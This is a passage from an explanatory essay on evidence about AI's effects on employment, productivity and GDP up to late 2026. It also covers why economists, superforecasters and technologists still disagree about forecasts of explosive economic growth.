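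Total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

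The gap comes from hiring, since young workers in exposed occupations have not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. The declines are largest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is steady or rising where they mostly use it to help with tasks. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI plays some part, because higher interest rates or a general hiring slowdown would not obviously produce it.

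Three problems make the cause uncertain.

- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ more graduates. In the sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to 9 points after an adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation. After further adjustments for interest rates and remote work it is 8 points, which chance could explain. Graduates may be facing a weak market for other reasons, but the adjustment could also remove part of a real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.
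- **Earlier trends.** Exposed and unexposed occupations had already moved apart during the pandemic. By November 2022 the exposed ones were back at roughly their earlier relative position, so the later fall is more than a return to normal.
- **The sample.** The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The sample contains few very small firms and more exposed occupations than the country as a whole.

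Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would amount to only about 1 percent of total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups.

Both views can explain a fall in junior hiring. Under the friction-heavy view, reduced hiring should come first, because a firm that is slow to reorganise can still leave a vacancy unfilled. Under the capability-first view, AI replaces junior work first, and the gap should spread to experienced workers as AI improves. There is a faint sign of a gap at ages 26 to 30, with 5 points in the sample that goes back to 2018 and 7 points in the main one. Adjusting for education hardly changes the first figure but cuts the second to about 1 point, and chance could explain either adjusted figure. A gap in that age group could also widen without any change in AI, because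 the people whom firms did not hire at 23 will soon be 27.

### Denmark, where researchers know which firms use AI

The American study has no data on which employers use AI, but Danish researchers can link surveys of AI use to official records of pay and employment. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024. They found no difference between adopters and others in how earnings and hours changed.

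The 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rules out effects larger than 2 percent on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The result holds for intensive users, early adopters and workers who report large gains from AI. Yet most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers had taken on new tasks such as checking AI's output. Humlum and Vestergaard did find that employment fell among young workers in exposed occupations, as in the United States. But according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the fall was not strongly linked to whether the employer used AI, so something else may have caused it in both countries.

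*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a later study by economists at Denmark's central bank, reached a different result. It identified firms that first used AI in 2023, estimated the path each firm's employment was following in 2021 and 2022, and measured how far employment later departed from that path, relative to firms in the same industry that did not use AI. Employment at the adopters was 6 percent below its earlier path after two years and 11 percent below it by late 2025.

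The whole effect comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15 percent below trend. Larger adopters kept total employment on trend but shifted it away from occupations exposed to AI. Across all adopters, employment was about 25 percent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 percent below in others. Firms hired fewer people rather than dismissing more, and wages did not change.

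The Danish studies conflict partly because Bonin and colleagues follow firms for about a year longer, and the gap kept widening. They also count staff every month, which can show that a firm has stopped recruiting even if its existing workers see no change in pay or hours. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on whole workplaces either, so the two studies do not fully agree about the period they both cover.

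Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. A manager who plans to keep the firm lean might both buy AI and hire less. Two years is also a short period from which to infer a trend, particularly just after a pandemic.

If AI did cause most of it, the result would partly support each view. Small firms apparently changed whom they hired within two or three years, much faster than factories reorganised around electric motors. Large firms, which have more to reorganise, kept their total employment on trend. The researchers attribute only about a quarter of the weak employment in AI-exposed industries to adoption, and found no clear effect on national employment. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, concluded that the people adopters would otherwise have hired had found other jobs, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).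 As with the insurer's forty-five claims handlers, the effect on GDP then depends on what those people now produce.

### Occupations, wages and new graduates

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes two other studies that looked for effects across the whole American labour market. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the shares of workers in jobs with different levels of exposure to AI had been broadly stable. Davis (2026) found that employment in the most exposed industries had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen.

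AI could be having an effect even if wages are steady. If firms hire fewer beginners and keep experienced staff, average pay in the industry can rise because fewer of its workers are on the lowest pay. Brynjolfsson and Bonin and their colleagues also find changes in employment without changes in pay.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines the summer of 2026, when AI use at work may have first become common enough to affect new graduates. It uses a national household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group, even when the measure included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

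This result is compatible with the ADP figures. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job that AI affects less, and would then count as employed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses in the exposed ones, so total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 2 percent.

The Census Bureau has also twice asked firms whether AI changed their total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change. Most of the firms reporting no change did not use AI. If only AI users reported a change, roughly a quarter of users did. But the answers are noisy. Two years earlier, 5.4 percent of firms reported a change, although only about 5 percent were using AI.

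The data so far show nothing like a collapse in demand for labour, but no prominent forecaster predicted one for 2026. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years, which runs to 2030. The jobs data are stronger evidence against the view that AI would have no effect on employment this decade than against forecasts like his.

### Productivity and GDP in 2026

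US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. It varies widely from quarter to quarter, and was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to the chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026).

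Labour productivity varies as much. The table uses figures for businesses outside farming from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Labour productivity growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

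Productivity is growing almost one percentage point faster than in the 2010s. If AI had caused all of that increase, its effect would already exceed most published forecasts. But growth in the latest year was hardly faster than the average since 2019, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of 2022. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. Alex Imas disagrees in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Imas at first saw no effect of AI in the national figures, but took a large upward revision in early 2026 as a sign that there was one.

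The productivity statistics are not precise enough to settle this. The usage-based estimates discussed earlier imply that AI has added perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since 2024. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated productivity growth for the latest year at 2.1 percent (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). A month later it raised the figure to 2.4 percent, a routine revision that was larger than AI's estimated contribution.

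Comparing industries removes some of this noise. Soto and colleagues group industries by high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services. But it was already growing faster there before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened since.

Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. People who hold the capability-first view expect this share to fall once AI replaces workers on a large scale. One record low is weak evidence that such replacement has begun, because the share also falls when profits rise quickly for other reasons.

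### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it, because GDP counts building a data centre the same way it counts building a hotel. The data centre building boom is therefore weak evidence of whether AI makes other work more productive.

Much of the equipment in data centres comes from abroad, and GDP includes only domestic production. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips and servers, investment rises by $100 million. Statisticians then subtract the $60 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million.

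US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and software investment grew at 9.6 percent, according to first estimates in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Imports made the net contribution to GDP growth much more modest, as the economist James Hamilton pointed out in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Most of the improvement in GDP growth over the previous quarter came from inventories, which are goods that firms have produced but not yet sold. After the estimates were revised, the economist Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that the subtraction for imported computers and chips was about as large as the boost from computer and software investment.

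Chinn's calculation leaves out data-centre buildings and the power stations that supply them, both built mostly by American workers. Soto and colleagues include both and find that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, although the net contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter.

Neither calculation shows how fast the economy would have grown without the boom, when some of the builders, electricians and money would have gone elsewhere. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, which Rainey attributes partly to competition from data centres. Carollo and colleagues also find that the boom has raised the price of memory chips and that AI has raised overall inflation.

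Heavy investment shows that investors expect AI to earn a great deal. This fits the capability-first view, whose supporters share that expectation, but it also fits the J-curve account of slow adoption, in which investment comes before the gains. Telling the two apart requires data on what the data centres later produce.

### Why small effects fit both views

On the friction-heavy view, the effects are small because firms have not reorganised around what AI can already do. On the capability-first view, they may be small because AI still can't do the last difficult task in most jobs, so employers still need a person in the job and save little. Either explanation would produce steady employment and ordinary growth in 2026, and so would AI being less useful than both sides believe.

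Suppose AI has raised output by 0.4 percent by the end of 2026. In one scenario, slow reorganisation adds another 0.2 percentage points every year. In the other, AI keeps passing thresholds and its total effect doubles every year.

| Year | Extra growth with steady gains | Extra growth with doubling gains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 |
| 2028 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
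| 2029 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2030 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The difference in 2027 is smaller than the last revision to productivity growth. It becomes obvious only in 2029, a year before the second economy adds more than three points to growth. National statistics would therefore give very little warning of a rapid acceleration.

### Measurements that could separate the views

If the need to reorganise work is what limits AI's effects, a better model should change little for years, whereas if the limit is a last difficult task that AI can't yet do, staffing should change soon after a model can do it. The most useful measurements for distinguishing these explanations therefore follow particular firms or occupations before and after a known improvement in AI.

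| Measurement | Friction-heavy view expects | Capability-first view expects |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of AI work per employee at the same firms each year | A slow rise | A rise of several times within two or three years |
| Staffing after AI can do a whole job | Less hiring, and a decline over a decade or more | A large fall within about three years |
| Licensed work that AI completes without a professional's review | Almost none this decade | Rapid growth wherever the law allows it, and pressure to change the law elsewhere |
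| Productivity in exposed industries compared with others | A roughly constant gap for years | A gap that widens every year |

In early October, 27.6 percent of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses. Regulation does not stop a clinic from using AI to write notes or answer the telephone, so counting firms that use any AI is a poor test of whether the law holds back AI in regulated industries. A better test would be the share of breast scans that AI reports without a radiologist in the European countries where Vara's certificate now allows it. If clinics there adopt the system within two or three years, the law was the main obstacle; if they don't, habit, liability or doubts about its accuracy must matter more.

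Programming is the best place to look for staffing changes after a jump in AI capability. Programmers need no licence, METR directly measures AI's progress on software tasks, and the dates of the largest improvements are known. Researchers could apply the Danish central bank's method to programmers in 2026 and 2027, comparing each firm's staffing with its own earlier trend and with staffing in occupations where AI improved less. They would need to record when each firm began using agents that work on their own, because almost every software firm already uses AI in some form.

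Researchers would need to measure how many hours of human work go into a comparable piece of software, as well as the number of programmers. If AI makes software much cheaper, customers may order so much more that firms keep all their staff, as the O-ring argument allows. A steep fall in hours per piece of software across most firms by 2028 would contradict the claim that reorganisation takes decades, even if employment did not fall. If the hours hardly changed even though AI could do the whole job reliably and cheaply, the result would be equally hard to explain on the capability-first view.

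## Starting beliefs, track records and why debate has not closed the gap

Measurements like these will take several years to collect. Until then, a forecast depends heavily on the forecaster's prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice gathered people with very different priors about AI and encouraged them to learn from each other, but their views ended up about as far apart as before.

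### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other risks. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by writing persuasive explanations and by predicting other people's forecasts accurately, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

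Superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that, in some year before 2100, world GDP would exceed its previous peak by more than 15 percent, so a rebound from a slump would not count. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent before the debate to 2.5 percent after it, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent. The experts' median therefore rose from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

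The 25 percent figure comes from very few people. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, compares the answers of people who took part in both the tournament and a follow-up survey with those of everyone in the survey.

| Median chance of 15% growth in some year before 2100 | Tournament | Follow-up survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
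| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| AI experts only | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

The gap with superforecasters almost disappears among the larger group of AI experts. But the survey offered no rewards for accuracy, and its results are inconsistent. The AI experts' median chance of "transformative AI" by 2070 was 15 percent, higher than their median for the same jump in world GDP by 2100, even though the survey defined transformative AI as exactly that jump. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. Rewording the question apparently changed the experts' answers more than months of debate had.

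The survey also asked about AGI, which it defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has equally profound effects. Superforecasters gave AGI a 13 percent chance by 2070 and the growth jump a 3.8 percent chance, while AI experts gave them 20 percent and 15 percent. If the jump could come only from AGI, these figures imply that superforecasters saw about a 29 percent chance of the jump given AGI, and AI experts 75 percent. This calculation is rough because it divides one median by another, but it is consistent with the 2026 conditional survey, in which the groups differed more over AI's effects than over its capabilities.

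Some participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. In comments on the institute's announcement, they said that their teammates were mostly anonymous and that a reply in the written threads could take more than a week. The institute's next project gave people much more time to consider each other's arguments.

### Two months of discussion among 22 people

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to discuss the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The results are therefore only indirectly relevant to economic growth.

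The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, held video calls and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, though many participants said the arguments had not caused their changes.

Both groups thought there was about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important cognitive fields. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

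Participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might bring their views closer. They expected one of the best questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects were not among the strong candidates. The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so people with less settled views may find it easier to agree. But the results make it hard to attribute the disagreement to participants not listening to each other.

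### Weak evidence and different priors

The economist Matt Clancy, who argued the sceptical side against Tamay Besiroglu in 2023, suggests a simpler explanation in the 2026 Asterisk essay. He thinks both sides' arguments are weak, and that people are right not to change their minds much in response to weak arguments. His example is Jones and Tonetti's model, which produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts the assumptions. Clancy thinks people's starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, "almost none of which is directly related to AI."

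Bayes' rule shows how two people can agree about a piece of evidence and still disagree about the conclusion. It uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose some new evidence is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as it is otherwise. A person who starts with a probability of 2.5 percent has odds of 1 to 39, which the evidence changes to 3 to 39, or 7 percent. A person who starts at 25 percent has odds of 1 to 3, which become 3 to 3, or 50 percent. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 22.5 to 43 percentage points. The table extends the example with more evidence of the same strength.

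| Pieces of evidence | Starting at 2.5% | Starting at 25% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 25% | 22.5 |
| 1 | 7% | 50% | 43 |
| 2 | 19% | 75% | 56 |
| 3 | 41% | 90% | 49 |
| 4 | 68% | 96% | 29 |
| 5 | 86% | 99% | 13 |

Enough evidence eventually leads people with different starting beliefs to agree, but each piece has to be independent of the others. Hearing the same argument about bottlenecks five times provides no more evidence than hearing it once. Clancy says today's debate uses the same arguments as in 2023, which would explain why it has made so little progress.

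But different priors can't explain everything that happened in the tournament. If both groups had judged the arguments the same way, their forecasts should have moved in the same direction. Instead, the AI experts' median didn't change and the superforecasters' median halved, as if they had seen evidence twice as likely in a world without explosive growth as in a world with it. The groups may have disagreed about what the arguments showed, or the superforecasters may have moved towards one another's forecasts rather than responded to the arguments.

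People can also disagree about how strong new evidence is. When AI solves a famous mathematical problem, someone who thinks growth depends mainly on AI's intelligence will take this as strong evidence of faster growth. Someone who expects nursing, construction and drug trials to hold the economy back has little reason to change their forecast, because they would expect about the same growth with or without the proof.

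### Where the priors come from

In their 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu assumed AI that could do most or all human work. They defined explosive growth as growth at least ten times as fast as in the past century, lasting at least a decade. Clancy gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance, and Besiroglu gave it 65 percent. To move from 15 to 65 percent, Clancy would need evidence about ten times as likely in a world with explosive growth as in one without it.

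Clancy starts from the steady growth of the past century, while Besiroglu starts from the longer history of accelerations in growth, which he thinks rules out a very low prior for another one.

Neither history leads to a single number. One simple method is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened from the number of times it could have. If it has not happened in *n* years, the chance that it will happen at least once in the next *m* years is

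*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The rule gives a 34 percent probability of a 15 percent jump in world output in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 if we count the past 150 years without one, and less than 1 percent if we count 10,000 years. The tournament's medians of 2.5 and 25 percent both fall within this range, so the choice of period alone could account for most of the disagreement. The rule also treats all years alike. Clancy could object that growth has varied so little from year to year that a jump to 15 percent is much less likely than the rule suggests, and Besiroglu that the modern economy can accelerate in ways a farming society could not.

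Economists and AI technologists draw on different forecasting experience. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) observes that people who predicted AI's capabilities well did so largely by extending steep trends, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Macroeconomists, however, have often been wrong when they assumed a productivity boom would continue. A reasonable person could spend ten years in either field and learn a forecasting habit that works badly in the other.

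Clancy also connects his doubts about the models with his doubts about AI. He does not think reasoning from limited data reveals much about an economy transformed by new technology. If he is right, even a vastly more intelligent machine may have to wait for experiments and experience, which would slow its effect on growth. If reasoning can accomplish far more than he thinks, economists should both trust their models of explosive growth more and expect AI to have a larger effect.

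Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar difference. Their sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, to which the worried group gave more weight. One commenter replied that this may not be a difference in temperament, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past.

### How each side explains the other's mistakes

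In *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, the technology investor Charles Ferguson (2026) argues that today's mostly young technologists are too optimistic, as technologists were in earlier periods of hype, and that mainstream economists have tunnel vision. Josh May writes that people who profit from AI have an obvious reason to believe in it, but that writers, artists and academics whose livelihoods AI threatens also have a reason to accept weak arguments against it.

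Economists can also suspect that people who work with AI every day notice its successes more than the ordinary obstacles in other industries. Technologists can reply that economists treat 2 percent growth as fixed, although economies have grown at that rate for only a short part of history.

These explanations are plausible, but they predict the direction of an error better than its size, and many individuals do not fit them. In the 2026 survey, the superforecaster who writes the Bayesian Investor blog predicted US growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times as large. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu defended a forecast of explosive growth while expecting AGI to take another three decades, so their forecast did not come from believing that AGI was close.

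Selection may also exaggerate the difference between the groups. A commenter on the 2022 tournament pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed through months of discussion about human extinction may have been unusually open to radical predictions. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

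### Forecasts of AI's capabilities

Track records let us judge forecasters without judging their motives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI's progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

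| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI researchers in 2024: year when AI solves a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | 2026 |
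| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No large effect | No large effect |

The first three rows measure capability, and those forecasts were much too low. Todd gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. The tournament's superforecasters gave a probability of only 9.7 percent to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

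Revenue and the share of tasks measure use rather than capability. Both were also higher than expected, which is modest evidence against the friction-heavy view. But neither measures how much more the economy produced, and Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

The last row tests economic effects, but almost everyone, including Todd, made the same forecast, so it does little to show who predicts those effects better. People who predicted AI's capabilities well have earned trust on that subject, and anyone who expects low growth because they think AI will stay weak should reconsider. Their record gives much less reason to trust their estimates of how very capable AI would affect GDP.

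Nardo's example suggests that skill in forecasting technology does not easily carry over to forecasting society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI. Its technical predictions, including that chatbots would develop into agents, held up well, but most of its political and cultural predictions did not.

### Forecasts of productivity growth

Economists' forecasting record covers productivity growth. The economist N. Kundan Kishor examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected ten-year forecasts of US productivity growth since the early 1990s, in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*

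| Date of forecast | Median forecast, per year | Growth over the following ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–98 | 1.5% | 2.1–2.7% |
| 2004 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 1.3% | Not yet known |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% | Not yet known |

The forecasters missed the computer boom, then expected it to continue just as it was ending. Kishor finds that their forecasts follow the recent past closely and miss turning points in both directions. An IMF (2019) article similarly reports that long-term growth forecasts rise after long periods of strong growth.

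Poor data explain part of the first mistake. In 1997 official statistics showed that productivity had grown only 0.7 percent a year over the previous ten years. The first estimate for 1996 was 0.8 percent, which statisticians later revised to 2.7 percent. The professional forecast of 1.5 percent was higher than the published figures, but too low in hindsight.

Economists sometimes overestimate growth, as British forecasters have done repeatedly. Soft Machines' *Should economists have seen the productivity crisis coming?* (2017) describes how, every year from 2010, the government's official forecaster predicted that productivity growth would return to 2.2 percent. Actual growth since 2009 had averaged 0.3 percent. Economists tend to expect growth to return to a rate they consider normal, and they do badly when the normal rate changes.

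That record gives technologists a reason to discount a confident forecast of 2 percent growth, but it is much weaker evidence for 15 percent growth. The largest errors in Kishor's data are slightly over one percentage point, so they support a wider range around economists' forecasts but don't show that growth is likely to fall outside it.

Economists who expected technology to raise growth have also expected it too soon. Rogoff (2018) thought it plausible that AI would significantly raise productivity growth within five years. Five years later, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, professional forecasters lowered their ten-year forecast for productivity growth to 1.3 percent.

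### What interest rates and share prices imply

Investors lose money if they are wrong, so their expectations may be more informative than the opinions of people with no money at stake. Interest rates are the most direct evidence of those expectations. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and companies with profitable uses for new machines also want to borrow. Less saving and more borrowing should raise the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation).

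A bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment in 30 years would lose about 90 percent of its value if the real interest rate on such bonds rose from 2 to 10 percent. An investor who was confident of explosive growth could make a fortune by betting against long-term bonds, and if many investors did so, rates would rise before the growth arrived.

Kishor uses professional forecasters' expectations for ten-year bond yields and inflation to calculate an implied real interest rate, which rose from about 1.0 percent in 2023 to 1.7 percent in early 2026. In a simple version of the standard model, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by one point. The 0.7-point increase could reflect certainty that growth will be 0.7 points faster, or a 7 percent chance that it will be ten points faster. But the same forecasters raised their productivity forecast by half a point,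 which accounts for most of the increase.

This is weak evidence, because Kishor's figures come from economists' forecasts rather than directly from bond prices. Before 2010, the forecasters' expectations of productivity and real interest rates tended to move in opposite directions. Actual bond yields also respond to government debt and central banks, so they could rise for reasons other than AI. Investors may also share the economists' priors, so a low rate would show that they don't expect explosive growth soon, but not that they have better information about it.

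Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and in simple models the two effects can cancel. An AI company's share price also depends on how much of the gain the company can keep. If competition forces AI companies to sell their services cheaply, customers could gain a lot while shareholders gain little.

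Investors have recently become more doubtful about AI spending. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites a November Bank of America survey of fund managers. The share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points. About 52 percent expected at least one of the largest builders of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. These answers fit poorly with a widespread expectation of explosive growth by 2030, though a fund manager could expect rapid growth and still think the companies paying for AI will earn poor returns.

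### Bets and changes of mind

A bet makes a disagreement precise, as with Moll's bet against any year of 15 percent growth per person by the end of 2033. Suppose a sceptic gives such a year a 2.5 percent chance and an optimist gives it 25 percent. If the optimist stakes $1, both expect to gain from the bet at any payout between $3 and $39, so they have plenty of room to agree on terms.

Explosive growth would also change the value of the winnings. If it made the optimist so rich that an extra dollar was worth only half as much, the optimist would need a payout of more than $6. Moll's bet also has a much shorter deadline than the tournament question, so a win for him would be evidence against forecasts of explosive growth by the early 2030s, but only weak evidence against forecasts of it in the 2050s.

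At the end of their debate, Clancy suggested to Besiroglu that they meet again once GDP per person had tripled. That would take 55 years at 2 percent annual growth and six years at 20 percent.

Some people have changed their minds before the outcome was known. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members how important AI would be compared with other technologies. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who responded in both the first and eighth rounds. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely description rose from 38 to 53 percent. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

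The comparison follows the same people, so it shows real changes of opinion. But those opinions are about AI's importance, which need not affect a growth forecast much, as the history of electricity shows. The professional forecasters also raised their forecast of productivity growth itself, from 1.3 to 1.8 percent. That is a large increase by their standards, but growth at that rate would still be below the average since 1947.

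AI systems might eventually add their own forecasts to those of economists and technologists. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. How well they handle conditional questions is still unknown, and the growth dispute is mostly about what would happen to the economy if AI could do nearly all human work. No economy has yet met that condition, so neither people nor AI systems have a track record of answering the question.
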